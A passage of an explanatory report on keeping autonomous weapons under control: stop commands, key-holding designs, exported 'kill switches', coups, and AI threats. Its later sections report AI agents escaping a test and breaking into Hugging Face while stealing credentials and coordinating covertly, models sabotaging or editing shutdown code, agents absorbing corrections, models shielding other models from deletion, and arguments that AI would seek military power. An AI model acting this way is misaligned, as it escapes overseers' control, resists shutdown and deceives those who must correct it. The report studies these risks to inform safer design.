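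They would also allow software updates only while a robot is at rest and connected by wire to an authorised charging station. This stops anyone from reprogramming it by radio, but it also prevents the owner from repairing a flaw while the robot is moving. The delay hardly matters for a drone that flies for an hour, but the owner of a weapon that stays out for weeks may know about a dangerous fault and be unable to fix it, and so has to rely on the stop command.

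Some of their other rules would not suit weapons. One would have robots announce their location, which in war would help the enemy target them. Another would make robots keep away from radio transmitters placed at sites such as oil refineries, but an enemy army would fit copies of those transmitters to its tanks. If the robots checked signatures on the keep-away signals, copying would be harder, but then every protected site would need a key that someone could steal.

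### When a stop command is worth the risk

An owner gains from a stop command if:

*chance of needing it × chance that it works × harm avoided > chance that the enemy can send it × value lost*

In this example with invented numbers, one weapon's mission has a value of 1. The owner has a 0.001 chance of needing the stop command, which works nine times in ten and then avoids harm worth 100. The enemy has a 0.02 chance of being able to send the command, which would make the owner lose the mission. The expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.9 × 100 = 0.09 and the expected loss is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, so the command is worth having.

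If jamming reduces the chance that the command works from 0.9 to 0.1, the benefit falls to 0.01 and the command is no longer worth having. With these numbers, the break-even chance is 0.2, so even a command that fails three times in four is worth having.

The reliability of a stop command has to be measured in the conditions where the owner would need it. The command might work in 90 per cent of exercises but far less often in real emergencies, because the jamming or damage that caused the loss of control may also block the command.

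The result also depends on whose harm the owner counts. Suppose only 10 of the 100 units of harm fall on the owner and the rest on foreign civilians. An owner who ignores the civilians gets a benefit of 0.009, less than the loss of 0.02, and leaves the command out, even though counting all the harm would justify including it. This is a serious weakness in the reassuring argument, because an army acting in its own interest would then leave out a protection that other people need.

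If a whole fleet shares one stop command, an enemy who can use it could halt every drone mid-attack, and the owner may lose the battle as well as the missions. If that makes each lost mission five times as damaging, the expected loss rises from 0.02 to 0.1, just above the benefit of 0.09. Dividing the fleet into groups with separate keys would reduce that loss, but the owner would have more keys to manage.

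The United States fits its test ballistic missiles with a device that lets safety officers destroy them in flight if they go off course. Its operational nuclear missiles don't carry one, so nobody can call them back after launch. In 1990, the physicist Sherman Frankel argued for fitting such devices to nuclear missiles in service, to guard against unauthorised or accidental launches. The standard objection is that an enemy who learned the codes could destroy the whole attack. Test missiles carry the device because no enemy is trying to stop them and a stray one could land on the country's own citizens.

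### Four designs

The simplest design is an authenticated stop command. Officers may object that keys get stolen, and that allied forces would have to share them to stop each other's weapons. Digital signatures partly answer this, since only the people who issue orders need private keys, and each ally can have its own. A weapon can also accept some keys only for stopping, so that a thief who steals one can halt the weapon but can't aim it.

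A second possibility is an order that expires unless someone renews it. The owner can then stop the weapon by not renewing the order, even under heavy jamming. But the enemy can also end the mission by jamming the renewals, which requires no keys.

How much this matters depends on how often the drone needs renewal. Suppose it needs renewal every ten minutes, and the expiry works 95 per cent of the time and avoids harm worth 95. The expected benefit is about 0.09, but if the enemy has a 0.3 chance of jamming the drone for ten minutes, the expected loss is 0.3. With a ten-hour interval, the drone can do more damage before it stops, so the harm avoided might fall to 40 and the expected benefit to about 0.04. But the enemy would have to block every renewal for ten hours. If the chance of that is 0.02, the expected loss is only 0.02, and the expiry is worth having. The drone also needs its own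 clock, because an enemy could falsify GPS time.

An army can also divide authority among several key-holders, as AuthGuard-R allows for high-risk actions. The military objection is delay. One holder may be asleep, dead or cut off when soldiers need the weapon. Suppose there are three holders, the army can reach each of them 90 per cent of the time, and a thief has a 1 per cent chance of getting each key:

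| Keys required | Enough holders reachable | Thief has enough keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The only key, with one holder | 90% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

Requiring any two of three keys is more secure and more dependable than relying on one holder. This comparison assumes that problems affect each holder independently, which would be false if all three worked in the same headquarters and the enemy bombed it.

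The number of key holders required can differ between orders. An army could let any one holder stop a weapon but require two to launch it, change its target or extend its mission. Stopping is then fast, and a thief with one key can only disarm the weapon. An army that feared being disarmed more than a runaway weapon would choose the opposite.

The fourth design choice is what the weapon does by default when its link fails. If it stops, the enemy can protect any target with a cheap jammer. Engineers in Ukraine have seen this happen often enough that they have built drones that continue. But if the weapon continues, its owner can't correct a mistake or honour a ceasefire. A compromise is to let the weapon finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen but not look for new ones. The 2012 American directive required this of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft, and the Ukrainian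 drones that raided Russian airfields in June 2025 worked in a similar way. Jamming then can't save a target once a person has chosen it, and the owner doesn't have to rely on the drone to choose the next one.

The compromise doesn't suit every weapon. A ship's gun that defends against missiles has to pick new targets within seconds, and it would be useless if it stopped whenever its radio link failed. But the crew can switch it off by hand, so losing the link matters less. The case for stopping by default is strongest for weapons that travel far from their owners and stay active for a long time.

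### Suppliers with a switch: the F-35 dispute

A stop command gives power to whoever holds the key, and that may not be the army that uses the weapon. In March 2025, newspapers across Europe asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. The F-35 has a pilot, but the same question would arise with an exported drone.

The idea of a "kill switch" in exported F-35s was not new, but it returned after Washington abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine (Trevithick and Rogoway, 2025, *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*). According to Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025), critics feared that the United States might have hidden such a switch in the aircraft's millions of lines of software. The Pentagon office that runs the programme replied on 18 March, "There is no kill switch." *There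 Is No Kill Switch Pentagon Denies F35 Rumours*, an article on the website of the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, traces the idea to an unsubstantiated rumour on social media. General Frederik Vansina, the head of the Belgian armed forces, said he had no indication that such a thing was possible.

No public evidence contradicts these denials, but a buyer who cannot inspect all the software has to trust them. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that two American allies were publicly reconsidering which fighters they would need. Margaret Kosal, a former American defence official, said in OPB's *The F-35 could be a casualty of Trump's soured relations with Europe* (2025) that the unease might be an early sign of lost confidence in the United States. Suspicion that a supplier holds a key can therefore reduce the supplier's sales, which gives manufacturers a reason to leave stop commands out of exported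 weapons or to hand over all the keys.

Trevithick and Rogoway argue that Washington doesn't need a kill switch, because it could quickly degrade a foreign F-35 fleet and soon end its use by withholding support. The aircraft depends on American spare parts, software updates and data about enemy radars. An enemy couldn't cut off this support with a forged radio command. However, withholding it would act too slowly to end an attack already under way, and would have no effect on a cheap drone that flies once and needs no spare parts.

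The US government has the same worry when it is the customer, and the presidential memorandum of June 2026 rules out off switches held by its suppliers. That will make it hard to persuade foreign buyers to accept American-held off switches.

### Obedient forces and coups

If the army holds all the keys and every safeguard works, the weapons will do what the person in command orders. This stops the enemy from taking them over, but makes it easier for the commander to misuse them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in a state, including an established democracy. They consider heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects the most likely to try.

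According to a summary of *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators rely on others, because they need personnel to use military force and civil servants to govern, and those people can refuse. In August 1991, members of a KGB special unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. If machines could do the soldiers' work, a leader would no longer need the soldiers' consent.

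Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. AI systems might be loyal only to an institution's leaders, they might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. For robots, the first danger amounts to having a single key-holder. The second amounts to a backdoor left by someone who worked on the software, who could then command robots that appeared to belong to the state.

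The argument concerns AI that is better than the best human experts at tasks such as planning, weapons development and hacking. Today's drones still need people to launch, repair and supply them, and those people could refuse to take part in a coup. But human soldiers are an imperfect protection, because armies have carried out many coups and soldiers have often obeyed orders to fire on crowds. Robots that obeyed only an elected government would make it harder for a general to stage a coup but easier for that government to stay in power after losing an election.

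Whether obedience helps or harms therefore depends on who can give the orders. A state could require a second key from outside the executive, perhaps from a court or the legislature, before armed robots operate on its own territory. Commanders would object that during an invasion they would need the robots at home and have no time to wait for approval. The outside body could release its key as soon as an invasion began, but a leader planning a coup might then falsely claim that one had begun. Giving the outside body a key that stops the robots instead would avoid the delay, but it would also give a hostile state one more office to infiltrate.

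### What governments have proposed

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) counts a weapon that nobody can terminate as unacceptable only if it also has four other features: lethality, the absence of any human intervention or control during the task, indiscriminate killing, and the ability to learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

Many weapons would be neither unacceptable nor acceptable on these terms. For example, a drone that attacks only tanks and learns nothing new would escape the proposed ban, but it would not count as acceptable if nobody could suspend it. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Gerald Mako criticises the requirement for all five features as remarkably narrow. He notes that China kept to it through the 2025 talks and that it leaves out many weapons China is developing.

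Under the UN expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises them automatically. Because of the "and/or", a drone with no antenna could comply if it had a timer, even though nobody could stop it before the timer ran out. The draft also calls for limits on how long and over what area a weapon operates, which would make a timer more useful.

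Governments disagreed about these measures on 1 September 2026, according to a machine-generated transcript from the United Nations (2026). The United States doubted that two of them, apparently including deactivation, were always necessary to comply with the laws of war on attacks. South Korea called the measures illustrative. Italy wanted to keep the deactivation clause as additional protection, and so did Human Rights Watch (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Cuba asked for an effective ability to intervene in, correct or deactivate a weapon.

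Ireland proposed the strictest wording. Humans would have to keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system", although they would not need constant direct control. The Irish delegate argued that a decision made once, before launch, means less the longer the weapon operates. Read literally, Ireland's wording would rule out a long-range drone that nobody can reach after launch. A United Nations transcript shows that Türkiye put on record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase.

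The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, its chair later told a United Nations committee. The review conference in November gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. For now, each army can decide whether its autonomous weapons need a stop command, a timer or neither.

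## What if the threat is an AI system?

Hardening a weapon may keep out an AI system that tries to break in from outside. Hardening alone does nothing about an AI inside the weapon that fails to follow orders, because that AI already has valid access to the sensors, motors and trigger. Almost all the evidence on both dangers comes from computer networks and laboratory tests rather than weapons.

### Intruders and insiders

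An AI intruder has to get past the same barriers as a human one. It needs a stolen key, a software flaw or a doctored part, and a drone that authenticates its orders will reject a forged one whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI tools make flaws easier for both owners and attackers to find, so hardening may become more difficult to get right, but it is still the appropriate defence.

Suppose that a drone's own AI interprets orders and plans the mission. The owner sends a stop command. The cryptographic check confirms that the command is genuine and passes it to the AI, but the AI continues the attack. The owner has lost control even though every protection against outsiders worked.

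| Measure | Against an AI that breaks in | Against the weapon's own AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authentication | Rejects forged orders unless the AI has stolen a key | No effect, because the AI ignores a genuine order |
| Separating the weapon's programs | Stops a break-in from spreading to the controls | Helps only with parts that the AI does not need for its job |
| Tamper-resistant casing | Protects the keys and code in a captured weapon | No effect, and may delay the engineers who have to fix the AI |
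| Separate circuit that cuts power to the trigger | Works if the intruder cannot reach it | Works if the AI cannot reach it |

The separate circuit works in both cases because it does not depend on the weapon's main software. Designers could isolate a weapon's own AI as the HACMS engineers isolated the helicopter's camera, but an AI that selects targets needs some connection to the trigger. They can allow it to fire only within a set area and only a fixed number of times, but it still decides what to hit within those limits.

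### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An *agent* is an AI model, usually a language model, that carries out a long task by itself by running programs and reading the results. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, but nobody had told them to attack another company. The tests ran on computers that were supposed to be isolated, and the agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

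OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and the agents rarely gave up, even on exercises that looked impossible. Some looked for answers elsewhere. Agents that should have worked separately had also set up an unauthorised message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up the work. They eventually ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took some private data, and then gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

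Most of these agents already had the answer they needed. They kept going because they wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had found it, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

Redwood Research and the testing organisation METR investigated the incident together. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board between 7 and 13 July, 700 of which joined the attack. OpenAI had asked the two groups to examine only that week, according to Fortune (2026), although the first message dated from 12 May.

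Three features of the case matter for weapons. The first is the lack of an ordinary motive. Armies work out whom to guard against by asking who would gain from stealing a drone, but Hugging Face had no quarrel with anybody. An AI agent might enter a military network to use something on it, such as spare computing power, for an unrelated task.

The agents also stole credentials, including a key that let them pass as administrators, which is the kind of theft that defeats authentication.

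Detection was also slow. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first exploited Hugging Face's systems. A team had noticed some of the agents' messages and internet use in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand what was happening. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. If an army took eight days to notice that it had lost control of a drone fleet, drones with short-lived batteries would have come down long before then.

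Other cases have been reported. According to The Decoder, METR has collected 44 cases in which developers' agents escaped from a test, invented results or did something their users did not want. The list includes cheating as well as break-ins, so 44 is not the number of intrusions. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) mentions that agents with no instruction to attack anything also broke into Australian government computers in 2026.

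### What the incidents do not show about weapons

None of the intrusions described here reached a weapon. The Hugging Face agents were looking for test answers, and Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents also attacked commercial servers connected to the internet, but an intruder can usually reach a drone in flight only by radio, and many military networks are not connected to the internet.

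Unfamiliar hardware may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees who were not robotics experts tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to Claude, the company's model, took about half as long as the team without it. The test shows only that a model can supply much of the missing expertise, because people did the work, with permission and with the robot in front of them.

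Armies may also send AI intruders on purpose. Help Net Security summarises documents obtained by The Intercept about an American programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The Army wants agents that can enter an enemy's network, copy themselves to other devices, disable their targets and then erase themselves, with "minimal human oversight". Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working version exists. The agents are supposed to report back as little as possible to avoid discovery. This creates the same conflict as a drone with no antenna, because an agent that hides its communications from the enemy also leaves its owner with little idea of what it is doing.

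The July attack reached Hugging Face from outside, but it began inside OpenAI, whose own agents, running on its own computers, went beyond their assigned task. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise think that better security controls alone won't prevent a repeat.

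### The stop-button problem

An AI might resist being switched off even if it has no fear of death or dislike of its owners. Suppose a program's mission is to hold a bridge, and it always picks the action most likely to make the mission succeed. If it has a 90 per cent chance of holding the bridge by ignoring a recall order and no chance by obeying, it will treat the order as an obstacle and ignore it.

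Rewarding the program for obeying a recall does not reliably solve the problem. If the reward is smaller than the one for holding the bridge, the program still resists, and if it is larger, the program does best by provoking a recall. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues examined fixes of this kind in *Corrigibility* (2015) and found none that fully worked.

Colijn and Podar describe a scenario in which commanders try to recall an autonomous unit after a confrontation has calmed down. The unit's objective is to "defend at all costs", so it treats the recall as contradicting that objective and fights on. They argue that the UN draft on autonomous weapons neglects this possibility because it assumes that people who are entitled to intervene will be able to.

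Colijn and Podar invented this scenario and ran no tests. It also assumes a design that a competent engineer would avoid, in which the recall order is only another input to the weapon's planning software. If a separate circuit cuts power to the trigger, the weapon cannot fire even if the software calculates that continuing is the better option. The problem is more serious if an AI is able to bypass the circuit, or if it directs other machines by radio, because cutting power in one place does not cancel orders it has already sent.

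### An order that changes almost nothing

If an AI system openly refuses an order, the operator knows that something is wrong. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a less visible failure called *correction absorption*. An agent that replans as it goes can accept an order, fit it into its existing plan and go on doing nearly what it did before. The operator receives an acknowledgement and may assume the correction worked.

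Sahoo proposes to measure this by dividing the change in behaviour that a correction produces by the change that the operator intended. A result of 1 means that the correction worked fully, and a result near 0 means that the agent absorbed it with almost no change in behaviour. A system would have to score at least 0.6 on moderate corrections and 0.9 on large ones, such as an order to abort the mission, before an army could buy it. The measure suits adjustments better than stop commands, because an armed drone that scores 0.9 on an order to abort might still fire before it gets home.

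This ratio feeds into one of six measures of how much control people still have. The others include how far the agent's beliefs differ from the operator's, how recently the two exchanged a full update, and what share of a swarm still responds. The overall score is the lowest of the six, so high scores on some measures can't offset a low score on another. The mission continues normally if the score is above 0.8. If it is between 0.4 and 0.6, the drones may take only reversible actions.

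Sahoo illustrates the scheme with eight surveillance drones that are watching a disputed river crossing:

| Minute | Event | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The mission starts | 0.92 |
| 23 | An enemy feeds in false sensor data, and three drones become confident that an important target is near the crossing | 0.64 |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to disregard the target. Two comply fully, but one acknowledges the order and moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere | 0.58 |
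| 33 | The commander resets that drone's beliefs about the target, and the system flags the false data source for all eight | 0.71 |
| 45 | A scheduled check confirms that all eight are back to normal | 0.86 |

This example is hypothetical. Sahoo ran no experiment with drones and chose every number, including the 22-minute recovery time. The example shows how the scheme is meant to operate, but not whether it would work that way in practice.

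The scoring also has a weakness, because a drone could ignore more than half of an order and, if nothing else was wrong, keep most of its freedom. Sahoo writes that the absorbed order pushed the score down to 0.58 and triggered the restrictions, but the drone's ratio of 0.4, divided by the required 0.6, gives 0.67, which would only have led to closer monitoring. The 0.58 comes from the gap between the drones' beliefs and the commander's. An armed version would be worse, because three drones would have had five minutes to attack the false target before the commander said anything.

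The scheme does include some protection that would suit weapons. Each action has a score for how hard it is to undo, with 1 for something irreversible such as authorising a weapon's release. When the total reaches the commander's limit, the agent must stop and ask. Each surveillance drone in the example has a limit of 5. An armed drone with that limit could fire five times before it had to ask, so a commander would presumably set a lower one. Software that the agent can't tamper with would have to keep the count.

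Sahoo also notes that an enemy could fake signs of trouble to push the score down and force a healthy swarm into its restricted mode, much as they could misuse a stop command. Sahoo suggests hiding the exact thresholds and varying them. That would make the attack harder to plan, but the commander would also find it harder to predict when the drones will stop.

A human commander could not follow six measures for hundreds of drones, and Sahoo suggests looking into AI systems for routine monitoring. But Duke University (2026) describes a Berkeley study in which AI models protected other models from deletion. One proposed explanation is that their training not to cause harm had generalized to "harm" to other AIs. If that happened in a swarm, the monitoring AI might not report a drone that had stopped obeying.

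### Experiments with shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has tested whether language models let people shut them down. In its 2025 software tests, a model worked through a series of tasks and learned partway that the computer would soon shut down. Several models, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown to finish their tasks. Critics blamed ambiguous instructions, so Palisade told the models that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Most models then resisted less, but Grok 4's resistance rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*.

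Palisade Research later put a language model in charge of a physical robot dog. The model saw through the dog's camera, and its task was to patrol a room with a large red button marked "DOG SHUTDOWN". When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for example by altering the code that carried it out. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that this happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this resistance rarer in simulation but did not eliminate it.

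Ten trials are too few to establish a rate, since 3 in 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 65 per cent. The experiment does show that a model can connect a button in the room with code on its computer and then change the code. Preventing the dog's shutdown was easy because the button worked through software that the model could edit, whereas a switch that disconnected the battery would have stopped the dog every time.

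The most detailed criticism comes from a team at Google DeepMind, which rebuilt the software test for the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to submit answers to maths problems, but asking for the next problem would shut it down before it could submit them. The team counted anything except immediate compliance as failure, a stricter standard than Palisade's. Gemini complied 7 per cent of the time with no instructions about shutdown, and 84 per cent when the user had warned it that a shutdown might come and that it must comply. When the instructions also made clear that shutdown mattered more than the maths, it complied in all 1,000 trials, and it still complied every time when told that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

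Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* concludes that the models were trying to finish their task and had not been told clearly which instruction took priority. They may also have been playing along with a test. Gemini's written reasoning mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle in 89 per cent of the trials where the model failed to comply despite a warning.

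One reader objected in a comment that this explanation is the worrying one. In the reader's view, a model that avoids shutdown because it would interfere with its task is following the logic of the stop-button problem, and clearer instructions only outweigh that logic for now. A member of the team replied that the results show models following instructions and protecting one particular task, which is much less than a general tendency toward self-preservation.

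For a weapon, the disagreement about motives matters less than the effect of the wording. Officers give ambiguous orders in every war, and a drone that keeps fighting because its instructions conflict is as dangerous as one that does so to preserve itself. The DeepMind team treats its results as evidence of accident risk. Armies should tell any such system that stopping comes first, since that seems to help a great deal. But the team does not claim that its wording would work elsewhere, and Palisade's similar wording worked less well even in DeepMind's version of the test. A thousand trials without a failure are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 30 drones in a fleet of 10,000.

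### How much of this applies to today's weapons?

Most autonomous weapons now in use could not resist shutdown in this way. Their software recognises a shape, follows it and steers towards it. It has no plan that a recall could interrupt and cannot represent the possibility of being switched off. Sahoo accepts this and writes that a pre-programmed targeting system "cannot absorb a correction".

Language-model agents are beginning to appear in military robots. The clearest example is Fury, a system from the American company Scout AI. In a demonstration in California, a commander gave Fury an objective in ordinary language. Fury drew up a plan, agents in a ground vehicle and several drones carried it out, and one of the drones blew up an empty truck. According to TechSpot, the attack took place without real-time human intervention, while Scout AI stresses that the commander approves the plan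 before anything moves. These accounts are compatible, but Fury also adjusts the plan as the situation changes, so the plan it carries out may differ from the one the commander approved.

Some of the robots' movements come from a *vision-language-action model*. Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Swarm control* explains that such a model turns video and a written instruction directly into commands for the robot. Engineers build it by further training an existing model on examples that pair instructions with video and a robot's movements. Because its behaviour is learned, it is as hard to verify as a target recogniser.

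Elsewhere the work is at an earlier stage or further from the trigger:

- The Pentagon is developing software with which one operator could command a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, and it had not finished in November 2026 (Sputnik's *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026), a Russian state outlet's report of an American statement).
- The US Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents to help small units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters. Argumenty i Fakty's *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, a Russian article, takes this from a GAO report on ten American projects.
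- MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built prototype agents that plan missions and generate flight paths.
- Researchers have published a general interface through which different language models can command small drones, in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026).

No public report seems to show a language-model agent choosing and attacking targets in combat. The developments above suggest that such an agent would probably run in the software that directs a fleet, not in each cheap drone. Hardening the drones would then help less, because they would accept only authenticated orders, and the planning AI's orders are authentic. If the AI misunderstands its commander, secure drones will carry out the mistake, and an outsider will find it hard to interrupt them. Designers can reduce this danger by letting a human's stop command reach each drone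 without passing through the planning AI.

People who sell or buy these systems disagree about how reliable they are. In February 2026, during his company's dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. Tampa Free Press' *One Voice, Many Machines* says the robots in Scout AI's system "never drift from the commander's original intent", but offers no test results. American officials talk more about speed. Help Net Security quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, as saying that "speed defines victory in the AI era". *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in simulated military crises, argues that without a rigorous understanding of how the models fail, nobody can tell which military uses they are fit for,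 if any.

Amodei's statement carries some weight because he was arguing against his company's immediate commercial interest. The company sells AI and had a contract at stake. AI makers' record in 2026 also supports him, as OpenAI could not keep its agents within the limits of a test it ran on its own systems.

### Would an advanced AI seek weapons?

So far the AI has either been an intruder with some unrelated task or a servant that follows orders badly. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, make a stronger claim, that an AI able to improve itself would tend to seek military power whatever its final goal. Their reasoning is roughly this:

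1. Some goals have no limit in space or time, such as making as many people as possible happy.
2. An AI with such a goal will come into conflict with others who want to use the same world differently, including its makers, governments and rival AIs.
3. It can pursue the goal safely only if it can defeat them or make them give way.
4. It will therefore acquire the means to do so, even if the goal is a kind one.

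They expect rivals to appear quickly. If 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random moment within one year, the second AI would arrive about eight hours after the first. They concede that most AI teams are working on narrower systems, and with ten teams the gap would be about a month. That might be long enough for the first AI to get far enough ahead to need little force.

Turchin and Denkenberger's claim depends heavily on its opening premise. They exclude AIs with bounded tasks, such as guarding a harbour until Friday, because these don't require defeating every government on Earth. They also define militarisation very broadly, to cover any instrument that can kill an opponent or change their will without negotiation. This includes hacking, so an AI could "militarise" without using a robot. The broad definition makes the claim easier to defend but less informative about weapons.

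They consider the objection that a superintelligent AI might foresee that an arms build-up would distort its original goal, and hold back. They answer that physicists foresaw the nuclear arms race in the 1940s but could not prevent it, because rivalry drove it. They also consider whether friendly AIs might show each other their source code to prove that they can be trusted, but an AI could show a fake. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has argued that an AI would avoid building an army because everyone would see it. He expects it to seize existing nuclear weapons instead, or to make a small weapon, perhaps a biological one. In his view, protecting existing weapons is more urgent, since an AI in a hurry would try to seize those first.

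The Hugging Face case gives the argument limited support. Some of the agents stopped working on their exercises and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, although their task was bounded and nobody had told them to do this. That fits the idea that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps. But the agents were not improving themselves or trying to defeat rivals, and collecting passwords falls far short of raising an army.

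Turchin and Denkenberger think that the first powerful AI is more likely to start by working with its owners than by rebelling, because escaping from its makers while improving itself would be harder than improving itself with their help. They therefore expect the winning AI to come from a project whose owners want power, most likely a military one. Hardening would not stop such an AI, because its owners would give it control of the robots. The danger at first would be the same as with any commander who misuses obedient robots, but the AI could still turn on its owners once it had taken over the world.

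Switching off such an AI might not end the fighting either. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that autonomous weapons could go on killing after the main AI halts or loses control of them. A robot that is following its last orders does not need the AI that issued them, so it would keep attacking until those orders expired, someone destroyed it, or it ran out of fuel and ammunition.

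## How much harm could be done before control is restored?

The accidents people most often cite as warnings about automated weapons involved Patriot missiles in 2003 and a South African gun in 2007, and killed twelve people in total. A single runaway weapon does limited harm because someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. The harm could be far greater if one flaw caused operators to lose control of a whole fleet, or if another state mistook the attack for a deliberate one.

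### What sets the size of an accident

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, treats risk as a combination of how likely a weapon is to behave in a way its operator did not intend and how much damage it can do before the operator corrects it or it stops by itself. He calls the second factor the weapon's *damage potential*. It rises with the power and number of its warheads, its rate of fire, its range and the time people take to intervene.

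Scharre compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars. Suppose all four have the same fault, and mistake friendly or civilian equipment for an enemy radar:

| Weapon | Time in the air | Who picks the target | What the fault can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARM, a homing missile | About 4.5 minutes | The person who fires it | Hit one wrong target close to the intended one |
| Harpy, a drone that crashes into radars | More than 2.5 hours | The drone | Hit one wrong target anywhere in a wide area |
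| Reusable drone that asks permission (hypothetical) | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | A remote operator | Hit one wrong target, after which the operator can refuse further attacks |
| Reusable drone that does not ask (hypothetical) | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | The drone | Hit wrong targets until its missiles run out |

The human operator in the third row may well approve the first bad shot, but the operator adds a pause between shots in which somebody can notice the mistake.

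A runaway weapon can also do harm without firing. Scharre credits disarmament researcher John Borrie with comparing it to a guard dog that no longer obeys. Friendly troops would have to keep out of the drone's area, much as if someone had accidentally mined it.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

Scharre thinks some failures will happen however good the design. He relies on *normal accident theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow argued that serious accidents will eventually happen in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*. In a complex system, the parts interact in ways that nobody can fully map. Tight coupling means a fault in one part spreads to others before people can react. Such accidents are "normal" because they result from the structure of the system, though they may be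 rare.

At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which switched off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. The reactor overheated. A relief valve opened to let out steam and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one, and a third of the water in the core escaped. As with the Israeli bomblets, a safety feature, here the relief valve, made things worse.

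Modern weapons are complex enough for the theory to apply. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorous testing leaves 0.1 to 0.5 errors in every 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, which at that rate would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Enemies also look for bad interactions in weapons and try to cause them, a problem nuclear plants mostly don't have.

Some organisations, however, run dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme of checks on design, materials and construction, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre accepts this record but doubts that many different armed forces could apply the same standard to all their autonomous weapons. He is probably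 right about cheap drones, which soldiers prepare near the front and whose designs change within months. A large autonomous warship is more like a submarine, and a navy that wanted to apply SUBSAFE standards to it probably could.

Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, has questioned whether Three Mile Island fits the theory. A relief valve had stuck open at a similar American plant 18 months earlier, and the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. That looks more like bad management than unavoidable complexity. The theory is also hard to test because it gives no accident rate. Anything with a constant chance of happening each year will happen eventually, so an "inevitable" accident could come next month or in ten thousand years.

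The disagreement affects what an army should do. If complexity causes the accidents, the army has to simplify the weapon, slow it down or do without it. If ignored warnings cause them, the army can repair the flaws it already knows about. Both accidents described below came after a warning.

### The Patriot shoot-downs

Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the invasion of Iraq it destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

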